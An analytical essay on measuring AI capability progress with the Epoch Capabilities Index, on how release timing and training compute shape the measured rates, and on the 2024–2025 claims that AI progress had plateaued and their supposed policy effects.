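| 10 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 20 |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 19 |

The slow progress in the first year is uncertain because GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130. The second figure is higher because GPT-5 was released three days before the chosen date. Using 6 August 2025 instead, when the best model was o3-pro at 147.5, would lower the rate to about 17.5.

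The estimated rate of progress also depends on the end date. On 10 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 169, a gain of 19 points in the 14 months since GPT-5, or about 16 a year. Using the 166 points Lee reported for Astra gives about 14 a year, in line with Epoch's September trend. The records show no sign of a slowdown after GPT-5, but whether progress became faster than the earlier trend depends partly on which version of the index is used.

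Comparing one record with the next would be much more misleading. Fable 5.2 came out 67 days after Astra and scored 5 points higher, a rate of 27 points a year.

Measuring between fixed dates doesn't completely remove the effect of release timing, especially over short periods. In Epoch's September data, the best score rose by 10 points in the year to 1 December 2024 and by 16 in the following year, which looks like an acceleration. If both years end on 1 January instead, the gains are 16 and 12 points, which looks like a slowdown. The difference comes mainly from o1, which entered Epoch's data on 17 December 2024. Over the full two years, the average gain is 13 points a year with the December dates and 14 with the January dates.

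The same method can measure progress for people who don't use the best model. GPT-4o, the best model available in May 2024, scored 129. Two years later, OpenAI's fast model, GPT-5.5 Instant, scored 144, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 162. Someone who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 Instant gained about 7 points a year, less than half as much as someone who always used the best model.

### Expressing a score as a date

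Points on an arbitrary scale are hard to interpret, so it can help to convert a score into the date when the best models reached it. The next table uses Epoch's September 2026 trend for reasoning models, in which one point corresponds to about 26 days.

| Model | ECI | Release | Date when the trend reached that score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | February 2025 | September 2024 | 5 months behind |
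| o3 | 147.1 | April 2025 | May 2025 | 5 weeks ahead |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | August 2025 | August 2025 | On the trend |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | November 2025 | July 2025 | 3½ months behind |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 143.6 | May 2026 | February 2025 | 14 months behind |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | 2 weeks ahead |

GPT-5's score was within a tenth of a point of the trend on the day it came out. By this measure the model was neither a leap nor a sign of a slowdown, even though it had a worse reception than any other OpenAI release since ChatGPT. Epoch included GPT-5 and later models when it drew the trend line, so nobody could have made exactly this comparison in August 2025. GPT-4.5, by contrast, was behind, because o1 had scored higher two months earlier.

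These positions are approximate. The 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so its date could shift by more than a month in either direction.

Dates can also avoid an assumption behind the annual rates, that a gain from 120 to 130 is equal to one from 140 to 150. Nobody can check that directly, because the size of a point depends on the formula. If a researcher uses actual record scores instead of a trend line, only the order of the models' scores matters, so stretching part of the scale would not change the result. For example, the first model to score higher than GPT-5.5 Instant was Gemini 2.5 Pro, in March 2025, so GPT-5.5 Instant was about 13 months behind the best models.

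A record score is higher than any before it, so placing it on a trend requires extrapolation. On the September trend, a score of 174 would correspond to about April 2027, five months after Fable 5.2 came out. Much of that lead over the trend may come from the change in the index, since Astra's three extra points alone equal about two and a half months.

### Benchmarks and real work

A high ECI does not show that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores.

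Companies can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which raises their ECI scores more than it improves their general ability. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch limits the effect of this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but neither prevents a company from training for a well-known test.

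Ho and colleagues also think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. The scores at the top of the scale are therefore among the most likely to change as Epoch adds results.

### Models that companies have not released

All these comparisons date a model from its release, not from when the company first had it. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. On 1 January 2025, the best released model was o1, at 143 points. If the o3 OpenAI announced in December was as good as the one it later sold, the company already had a model at about 147. At the September trend's rate, that gap is almost four months of progress.

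Claude Mythos Preview is a more recent example. Anthropic restricted access to it in April 2026, and Epoch's September data don't include a score for it. The best score at the time was GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.6. If the preview was close to Fable 5's 162.5, as Anthropic's comparison with Mythos 5 suggests, it was up to 4 points ahead of any generally available model.

Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*. Its scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores, so outsiders can't use them to place an unreleased model on Epoch's scale.

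A constant delay between building and releasing models would not affect the measured rate of progress, because it would move every date by the same amount. If the delay shrank, released models would improve faster than the technology, and none of Epoch's four methods corrects for this. But to explain the whole acceleration, the delay would have to shrink by about a year and a half, enough to make steady progress of 8 points a year look like 15 from April 2024 to December 2025. Companies would then have been holding back their best models for at least a year and a half in April 2024, far longer than the four months between o3's announcement and release.

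A growing delay between developing a model and releasing it could look like a slowdown in progress. Outsiders would find the delay hard to recognise at the time, because they usually learn how long a company has had a model only after its release, if at all.

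## How disappointing releases became claims that progress had stopped

The first large wave of claims that AI progress had stalled was about a model OpenAI had not yet released. In November 2024, Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati (2024) reported that the models behind ChatGPT seemed to be improving more slowly, in an article for the news site The Information titled *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*. Their main example was Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5. The second wave followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025.

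In both waves people made three claims: that one model was disappointing, that pre-training was bringing smaller gains, and that AI as a whole was slowing down or had stopped. One disappointing model is only weak evidence that AI as a whole is slowing down or has stopped. The company may have built that model to be cheap, or post-training may be improving quickly while pre-training slows.

### The Orion reports of November 2024

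Garrison Lovely quoted The Information's report at length that month in The Obsolete Newsletter. In May 2024, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Employees who tried the trained model said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. Orion was better at language tasks, possibly no better at programming, and might cost more to run. Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* quotes a Bloomberg article reporting that Orion had missed OpenAI's performance target and that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns.

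*Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that pre-training compute increased much more from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than from GPT-4 to Orion. Orion was therefore likely to bring a smaller gain than GPT-4 had, even if pre-training worked as well as before. However, this doesn't explain why Orion missed OpenAI's own target.

The claim about pre-training carried more credibility when it came from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was an early advocate of improving models by making them larger. He told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) lists several possible reasons: AI companies had used up the easily accessible text, very large training runs were prone to hardware failures, and electricity was in short supply. Lovely pointed out that Sutskever's new company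 had much less money than its competitors, so it suited him to say that size no longer mattered so much.

Sutskever was not saying that AI had stopped improving, and most of the Reuters article is about improving it another way, by letting a model compute for longer before it answers, as o1 does. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, said that in his work on poker, letting a program think about a hand for 20 seconds had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer.

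Sparks (2024) drew a broader conclusion in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, written for Georgetown University's law school, suggesting that an era of "explosive, exponential AI growth" might be ending. Sparks also described Orion as not reliably better than GPT-4, which is harsher than The Information's report of doubts about certain tasks, such as programming.

Gary Marcus had argued since March 2022 that deep learning, the technique behind all these models, was "hitting a wall". In *CONFIRMED: LLMs have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns* (2024), he treated the Orion report as proof. Language models work with the statistics of language and have no explicit store of facts to reason from, so in his view more data and computing power can't stop them from making things up. He also argued that investors had valued AI companies as if scaling would lead to artificial general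 intelligence (AGI). The bubble might burst quickly once they saw that scaling would not get there and that every company was ending up with much the same product. Marcus did not expect language models to disappear, and he thought other approaches could produce trustworthy AI.

The Orion report supports only part of Marcus's argument. It describes smaller gains from one large model, as he predicted, but a shortage of data or a difficult training run could also explain them. The report doesn't show that the lack of an explicit store of facts is the cause.

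The replies in 2024 mostly accepted the news but disputed its scope. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the European think tank CFG, stressed that pre-training is only one part of AI development. Lovely had predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of models would bring a smaller jump than GPT-4 had. He now concluded that returns to pre-training were levelling off but that deep learning in general was not, because o1 offered another way forward. His main doubt was about the computing required, since OpenAI's chart for o1 showed steady gains on a test only as the computing used for each answer grew exponentially.

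On 20 December, about six weeks after the first Orion report, OpenAI announced o3, which showed large gains in mathematics and programming. It then became much harder to argue that AI progress had stalled, although a person could still believe that pre-training had.

### The articles after GPT-5

After the GPT-5 launch, New Scientist ran the headline "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". The article cited the fact that GPT-5 had gained less on many benchmarks than GPT-4 had. The two benchmarks that its journalist named to Lovely were close to saturation.

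Cal Newport, a computer scientist, made a more careful case in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published in The New Yorker on 12 August. He began with a 2020 paper in which OpenAI researchers found that language models improved predictably as they grew. GPT-3 and GPT-4 seemed to confirm the pattern, but Orion seemed to break it. According to Newport, companies then turned to post-training because they needed another source of improvement. He compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to tuning it. Tuning can make a Camry more useful, he wrote, but "no amount of tweaking will turn it into a Ferrari".

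Newport granted that GPT-5 wrote better code than its predecessors, but he considered the recent gains narrow, closer to a software update than to the leap to GPT-4. He cited Apple researchers who found that reasoning models' performance fell to zero once puzzles became complex enough, and Arizona State University researchers who called such reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the range of the training data. He also quoted Marcus, who said he did not hear many companies describe the 2025 models as much more useful to them than the 2024 ones. Newport expected steady, gradual advances and dramatic changes in programming and academia, though perhaps no massive disruption of the job market.

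This argument depends partly on how OpenAI released its models. Newport wrote that progress "seemed to slow" after GPT-4 because OpenAI went more than two years without a new blockbuster and instead made specialised releases that the public found hard to follow. Those releases included o1 and o3, which accounted for most of the measured gain. He also described GPT-5 as a refinement of existing products. If so, its modest improvement over o3 is weak evidence of what a larger pre-training run would have achieved, and Newport's evidence on that point is still Orion.

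*Is AI hitting a wall?*, a Financial Times article by Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025), collected the views of experts who made different claims. Marcus called GPT-5 the "central icon of the entire approach of scaling to get to AGI" and said it hadn't worked. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the situation to the 1980s, when investors abandoned AI because it wasn't making money. He was warning about investment, which can collapse while the technology is still improving. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, saw diminishing returns from models trained purely on text but said that deep learning on video and other data was "definitely not hitting a ceiling".

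Marcus's statement depends on the assumption that GPT-5 was an attempt at scaling. The article supports that assumption with estimates that OpenAI had used hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

The experts' claims and the headlines can be sorted by what they are about:

| Subject of the claim | November 2024 | August 2025 |
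|---|---|---|
| One model | Orion improved less than GPT-4 had | GPT-5 was an incremental update |
| Pre-training or language models | Sutskever: gains from scaling up pre-training have plateaued | LeCun: diminishing returns from models trained purely on text |
| AI as a whole | Sparks: exponential growth may be ending | New Scientist: AI progress is slowing down |

*GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?*, an academic's essay for The Conversation, suggested that if OpenAI was now putting its effort into a router that chooses between models, it might be admitting that the models themselves could not get much better. But a company whose models were improving would still have reason to build a router if the best ones were expensive to run. The essay also speculated that GPT-5's reasoning model might only be a way of querying existing models repeatedly.

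The claims grew as other outlets repeated them. On the website Futurism, Joe Wilkins covered Newport's article in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, under a line stating that progress was "slowing down to a crawl". NPR interviewed Newport on 23 August about whether AI had hit a ceiling, according to WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station. Besides disappointment with GPT-5, the introduction cited three things that were not about what a new model can do: an MIT report on the value of AI in the workplace, Altman's remarks about a bubble and a fall in technology shares.

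In March 2023, hundreds of experts called for a pause in the development of models more powerful than GPT-4. After GPT-5 disappointed, Calcalist also wrote that the model had shown their fears about AI safety to be misplaced. At most, the release showed that GPT-5 itself was not dangerous in the way they feared.

### Replies from Lovely and Mowshowitz

Lovely's main reply in Obsolete was that critics had compared GPT-4 with much older technology but GPT-5 with its newest rivals. He also doubted that any company would repeat GPT-4's impact while releases were so frequent, at least until AI could automate AI research.

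Lovely conceded more to the critics than his title, *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, suggests. He allowed that GPT-5 might be a relative slowdown, and he wrote that some advances matter more than others of the same measured size. GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, for example, and models that could follow them opened up a mass market, but fewer such thresholds remain as models improve. He also cited two METR studies that support Newport's doubts about benchmarks. In one, AI tools seemed to slow programmers down, though the programmers thought they were faster. In the other, code that passed automated tests still needed a lot of work before anyone could use it.

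Mowshowitz compared the reaction to GPT-5 with the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Many people had concluded from R1 that China had caught up with the United States, and American technology shares fell by about a trillion dollars. Mowshowitz considered R1 a good model but well behind the best. He argued that the circumstances of its release had made it look better than it was, and that similar circumstances made GPT-5 look worse:

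| | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A story about a $6 million model made it seem cheaper than it was | People assumed a much more expensive scale-up than it was |
| First experience | A clean app that showed the model's reasoning | Message limits, missing models and a broken router |
| What people judged | A new style that flattered the model | Often the fast model instead of the reasoning model |
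| Timing | Favourable in the order of releases | Directly after a release by Anthropic, and after o1 and o3 |
| Story about momentum | China was gaining | OpenAI was failing |

The comparison is useful because the same kinds of error can push opinion in either direction, but it fits commentators and investors better than users. On Reddit, posts about DeepSeek's models became more negative after R1, mainly because the service kept failing. Investors also behaved differently the second time. Heikkilä and colleagues reported that Nvidia's value was close to its record in mid-August and that shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, had risen more than 50% in a month. Mowshowitz took this as a hint that GPT-5 was not really bad news, but share prices reflect expected profits, and companies can earn a lot from models that are no longer improving quickly.

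Mowshowitz also disputed how the Financial Times used its evidence. Altman had told reporters that chatbots like ChatGPT were "not going to get much better", but also that the underlying models were still improving rapidly. Mowshowitz thought Altman meant that ordinary conversation left little room for improvement, unlike programming or research. The article also quoted Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, whose team found GPT-5 "consistently mid-tier" across a range of tasks but cheap and fast. Mowshowitz thought this described the version for ordinary users, which OpenAI had designed to be cheap and fast.

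The sharpest dispute was about a quotation from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The first version of the article included his remark that people would naturally focus more on applications and less on AGI, but left out his next sentence, where he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper restored the sentence after Brundage complained. Lovely called the omission "egregious" and objected that the newspaper had not marked the change as a correction.

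In a later video, Brundage gave a reason why people disagree about the pace of AI. According to Mowshowitz's summary, models at any given speed and price improve steadily, but progress looks faster to people who follow reasoning models, and faster still to those who can see the expensive models inside AI companies.

### How the claims held up

Newport repeated his argument on his own website about two weeks after the launch, advising readers that it was safe, "at least for now", to pay less attention to technology executives' more extreme claims. People who followed OpenAI's numbered models had some reason to agree with him that autumn, because GPT-5.1, released in November, scored no higher on the ECI than GPT-5.

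The broadest claim, that AI as a whole had stopped improving in August 2025, was no longer reasonable by June 2026. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a longer estimated time horizon than GPT-5, but the estimates were too uncertain for that release alone to settle the matter. By April 2026, the best released model was almost 9 ECI points above GPT-5, a gain close to the usual rate of progress. In June, METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than three times as long as GPT-5's.

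The narrower claims have held up better. Measured progress has been fastest in programming and mathematics, which fits Newport's account of post-training, and models have remained weaker at work that requires judgment. His claim that pre-training could yield little further improvement has looked weaker since September 2026, when OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra partly to "big bets" in pre-training, though it did not say how much of the gain came from pre-training.

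### Whether GPT-5 changed American policy

Several writers argued that the disappointment had affected the US government. Their main evidence was a post on X by David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, and the government's decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's best chips at training models but still very good at running them.

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces Sacks's post in full. Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" about a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave all others behind. He said that models from several companies instead had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths, which he called a "Goldilocks" situation. He did not mention GPT-5 by name or claim that progress had stopped. "None of this is to gainsay the progress,"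 he wrote, and added that the situation could change.

Sacks's post is poor evidence that officials believed in a plateau, because it is about the gap between AI companies, which can stay small even if they all improve quickly. Marginal Revolution's writer was "quite pleased" with GPT-5 and still agreed with Sacks, so people could reach his conclusion without being disappointed in the model.

Heikkilä and colleagues wrote that Trump made a deal with Nvidia to restart H20 sales "soon after" the post. Lovely also placed the decision to allow the sales after the post. The table lists the 2025 events in order, using dates from Fortune, Reuters' *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China, official says* (2025), Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) and Lowenkron and Sasso's *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (2025).

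| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The US government bans sales of the H20 to China |
| 14 July | Nvidia announces that the government has promised to grant licences |
| 6 August | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, meets Trump |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 8 August | An official says the Commerce Department has started issuing licences |
| 9 August | Sacks publishes his post |
| 10 August | Reports appear that Nvidia will give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China |

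The government promised the licences in July, 24 days before GPT-5 came out, and began issuing them before Sacks wrote his post, so neither the release nor the post can have caused the July decision. Only the news of the revenue deal came after the post, one day later, and that deal set the terms of sales the government had already agreed to allow.

Officials gave other reasons in July for allowing H20 sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", referring to an agreement under which China would resume rare-earth shipments, according to Reuters' *Exports of Nvidia H20 GPUs to China Tied to Rare-Earth Shipments* (2025). Sacks argued that the sales would take business away from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). He also called the H20 "heavily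 deprecated" in Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Officials may have had other motives, but none of these public justifications depends on a view about GPT-5.

Mowshowitz feared that the reaction to GPT-5 would lead to bad policy, but he rejected the idea that it had caused this policy. "Causation doesn't run backwards in time," he wrote. Sacks and others had wanted American companies to win as much of the world chip market as possible since before GPT-5, which was only their latest talking point.

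Later decisions on chip exports did come after the GPT-5 launch, so the launch could have influenced them. Soon after it, Trump said he might allow sales of a weakened version of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, according to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*. The newsletter also cites reports that White House technology staff had not vetted the H20 revenue deal, which makes it less likely that their opinion of AI progress determined its terms. In December, Trump agreed to sales of the H200, another advanced Nvidia chip, Fortune reported. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the discussions who gave a different reason, that Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance.

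There is better evidence that GPT-5 changed the conversation in Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, wrote that many people there who barely used AI were asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". It also includes a reply from a commentator called Prinz, who argued that this "proof" depended on which model OpenAI had chosen to call GPT-5. Statements like Krishnan's could have affected how urgently officials prepared for more capable AI, but such an effect is much harder to date than a chip licence.

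### Small steps and public warning

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment was supposed to keep governments and the public informed. Altman told the US Congress in May 2023 that people and institutions needed time to adjust to increasingly capable AI, and that using the technology had brought more of them into the discussion. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, he said that "AI and surprise don't go together" and that OpenAI's goal was "not to have shock updates to the world", so that society could decide on rules before it was under pressure.

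Gradual release lets schools, employers and regulators learn from a model's faults while it is still fairly limited, and gives them longer to prepare for the next one. An article in Transformer argues that the policy mostly worked, and that the debate about regulation would have been very different without GPT-4, o1 and o3. In its view, OpenAI's mistake was giving an incremental model a name that led people to expect a much larger improvement.

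Lovely goes further, suggesting that iterative deployment may be "intrinsically flawed" as a safety strategy because the public and the media dismiss each small improvement. He calls this a "boiling frog" situation, after the frog that stays in slowly heated water because it never notices the change. Small steps give people time and practice to adapt to AI, but people may take a warning about it seriously only when something changes noticeably.

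The history of GPT-4 gives the objection some support. Soon after that large and sudden step, the leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly that advanced AI could threaten human survival. By August 2025 models were far more capable, yet many people felt less urgency. But the public had only just discovered chatbots when GPT-4 arrived. Novelty probably caused part of the alarm, so another jump of the same size might cause less.

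Experiments on climate data offer an analogy. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed some people a town's winter temperatures over many years and others a record of whether its lake had frozen each winter. People who saw the lake record judged the impact of climate change to be greater, although both showed the same warming. They tended to see a sudden shift where the temperature graph showed a slow rise among large yearly variations. A whole-number model release may similarly make gradual change look like a sudden event. The analogy is loose because the participants looked at graphs of a familiar danger, while AI users try a product they may like.

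Lovely's second example shows that small steps can mislead experts too. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. The company concluded that they might slightly increase what people could do with biology compared with other open models, but would not substantially advance the frontier. Suppose each new open model increases some risk by 10% over the models already available. A company that compares each release only with the previous ones can call every increase marginal, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰). Nobody can reliably withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. A fixed limit on the total risk would avoid this problem without requiring larger or less frequent releases.

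If companies held models back to make each release more striking, people would get their warning only when the more capable model was already finished. Outsiders would also have to rely on companies to disclose what they had built. Lovely and Mowshowitz both expect companies to have growing reasons to keep their best models private, because a model that is very good at AI research is worth more to its developer if competitors can't use it. The public would then no longer learn about the most important models through iterative deployment.

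## Release timing, training compute and other explanations compared

Claims that AI progress had plateaued came in two large waves, in November 2024 and August 2025. Garrison Lovely and Nathan Lambert both suggested that frequent releases hid progress by cutting it into small steps. Other writers blamed a pause in training compute, or GPT-5's name or messy launch. Most of the people who made the claims thought AI really was slowing down. Each explanation implies different timing for such claims.

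| Explanation | When plateau claims should appear |
|---|---|
| Short release intervals | More often as intervals shrink, because each step gets smaller |
| A pause in training compute | After flagships that used little more compute than their predecessors, and less often once compute grows again |
| An inflated name | After new whole-number versions, but not after decimal updates with similar gains |
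| A faulty launch | After launches with broken or missing features, fading once the company fixes them |
| A real slowdown in useful ability | For long periods and about several companies, whatever the names and dates |

### Compute between GPT-4 and GPT-5

GPT-5 broke the pattern of a 100-fold increase in training compute with each whole-number version. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which had used about ten times as much as GPT-4, though the exact figures are uncertain.

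Other companies' models followed a similar course. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or 56-fold in total. These trends are compatible because the models with the most compute were often not the best ones. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and did not count as a 10²⁶-operation model (quoted in Willison, 2025).

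Training compute for flagship models fell behind its earlier trend, while measured capability improved faster. Epoch AI attributes this to a change in post-training. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, the methods behind reasoning models let developers gain at least as much from tripling post-training compute as from tripling pre-training compute.

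A simplified example shows why companies took this route. Suppose a company spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pre-training spending would add $400 million, while tripling post-training spending would add $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that with the new methods a developer could cut pre-training to about a tenth, or $20 million in this example, without losing performance. It calls the tenfold figure rough because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

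OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. But post-training a larger model makes every experiment slower and more expensive, and OpenAI did not have enough high-quality training tasks. It was also short of time, because Anthropic was ahead in programming and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023.

Chips were another limit. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as fast, so a run 100 times as large would need about 800,000 of them for the same period. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and it needed many of those to serve customers. The article draws heavily on Epoch's work, and its author copy-edited one of the pieces it relies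 on, so it does not independently confirm Epoch's account.

These figures cover only the final training run, and OpenAI's computing as a whole did not pause. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

### Larger runs in 2026

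Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in eight months, and after that companies could no longer increase it cheaply.

The forecast was correct, if OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra is accurate. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called Astra's training run its largest and said the run had used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. GPT-4.5 was also an OpenAI model, so its run must have been smaller. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* adds that OpenAI's suppliers plan to bring 400,000 chips online for what comes next.

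OpenAI has not published how many operations Astra's training took, but the chip count allows a rough guess. One of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, or 7.5 times as fast as an A100. If 100,000 of them ran for as long as GPT-4's 25,000 A100s did, Astra used about 30 times GPT-4's compute and three times GPT-4.5's. The run may have been longer or shorter, and using less precise arithmetic could have doubled the total. Even so, Astra used far less than the 10,000 times GPT-4's compute that the old rule of thumb implied for a model two whole version numbers above GPT-4.

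Public estimates of Claude Mythos Preview's training compute are only guesses. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ operations, roughly 50 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. That would be close to the long-run trend for the largest training runs. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* got a similar figure by assuming that 300 megawatts of chips ran for three months at 40% of their maximum speed. Both estimates start from the computing power Anthropic could have had available, so they are weak evidence of what it used. In mid-2026, the largest known training run listed by Epoch AI was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

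### The main releases side by side

The next table compares the main releases of 2025 and 2026. Gains are in ECI points, measured from the model in the third column.

| Release | Training compute | Time since earlier model | Gain | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | About 10 × GPT-4 | 9 months after GPT-4o | 9 | Widely seen as disappointing |
| o3 | Under 3 × GPT-4 | 4 months after o1 | 4 | Little change in mood on Reddit |
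| GPT-5 | Less than GPT-4.5 | 4 months after o3 | 3 | Second wave of plateau claims |
| Gemini 3 | No reliable estimate | 3 months after GPT-5 | About 3 | No new wave of plateau claims |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No reliable estimate | 6 months after Claude Opus 4 | 7 | No new wave of plateau claims |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Perhaps 50 × GPT-4 | 2 months after Claude Opus 4.6 | About 8 | Alarm, and accusations of exaggeration |
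| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's largest run, perhaps 30 × GPT-4 | 8 weeks after GPT-5.6 | 2 to 6 above the best rival | Praise, and a dispute over the term AGI |

The gains come from several versions of the index, so differences of a point or two mean little. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* read the Mythos Preview figure off a chart of Anthropic's own index. Astra's range reflects two of Epoch's comparisons. Epoch gave it 169 points on launch day, against a previous best of 163, according to Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Lee's analysis put it only two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

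Training compute alone explains the 2025 cases poorly. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a much larger compute increase than o3, but it disappointed people. o3 used less than a third as much compute as GPT-4.5, yet its announcement in December 2024 did more than any other event to end the first wave of claims that AI progress had plateaued.

GPT-4.5 seems to have disappointed OpenAI too. Speaking to Transformer, You said he believes the company found it worse at programming than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model, and that from OpenAI's perspective this was "a big disaster". The two models' published scores on SWE-bench Verified fit that account.

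But GPT-4.5 was not a sign that pre-training had slowed down. It scored about 12 ECI points more than GPT-4, which had come out almost two years earlier. That is a gain of about 6 points a year, the same rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives for models without reasoning. The match is partly luck, since GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, and GPT-4.5 probably helped to set the trend. Staying on that trend also took ten times as much compute as GPT-4 had used. People compared GPT-4.5 with reasoning models, which were improving by 14 points a year.

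### Faster releases in 2026

If short intervals alone produced plateau claims, there should have been many in 2026. At 14 ECI points a year, OpenAI's shorter release intervals cut its average gain per release from about 2.0 points in 2025 to 1.3 in the first half of 2026. By September, even specialists found the pace hard to follow. Willison notes that new Grok and MiMo models came out one day and Claude Opus 5.5 the next, followed about an hour later by GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. He expected it would take a while "to get a good read on" them all.

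Plateau claims nevertheless seem to have become rarer. Nobody appears to have counted them, so the evidence is mostly what well-known sceptics said about the new models. Gary Marcus is the most useful example because he was prominent in both waves. In December 2025, shortly after Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out, he still argued that language models were not delivering the revolution their developers had promised and probably never would, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). When Astra came out nine months later, he wrote that it looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested "a genuine advance", in a passage quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*. Marcus felt vindicated because Astra seemed to build the explicit symbolic models of the world that he had long argued AI needs.

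Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, had predicted "unfair disappointment" before GPT-5. He thought Astra had the opposite problem of being "too good", because nothing it did in the world could match its test scores. He no longer questioned whether models were improving, but he doubted that they would soon change much outside a computer screen, since people and institutions adapt slowly.

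Other critics objected to the claim by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the AGI era had begun. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that AGI has no definition stable enough to test, though she acknowledged that Astra "may demonstrate remarkable new capabilities". In 2025, critics had usually complained that new models improved too little on the previous ones.

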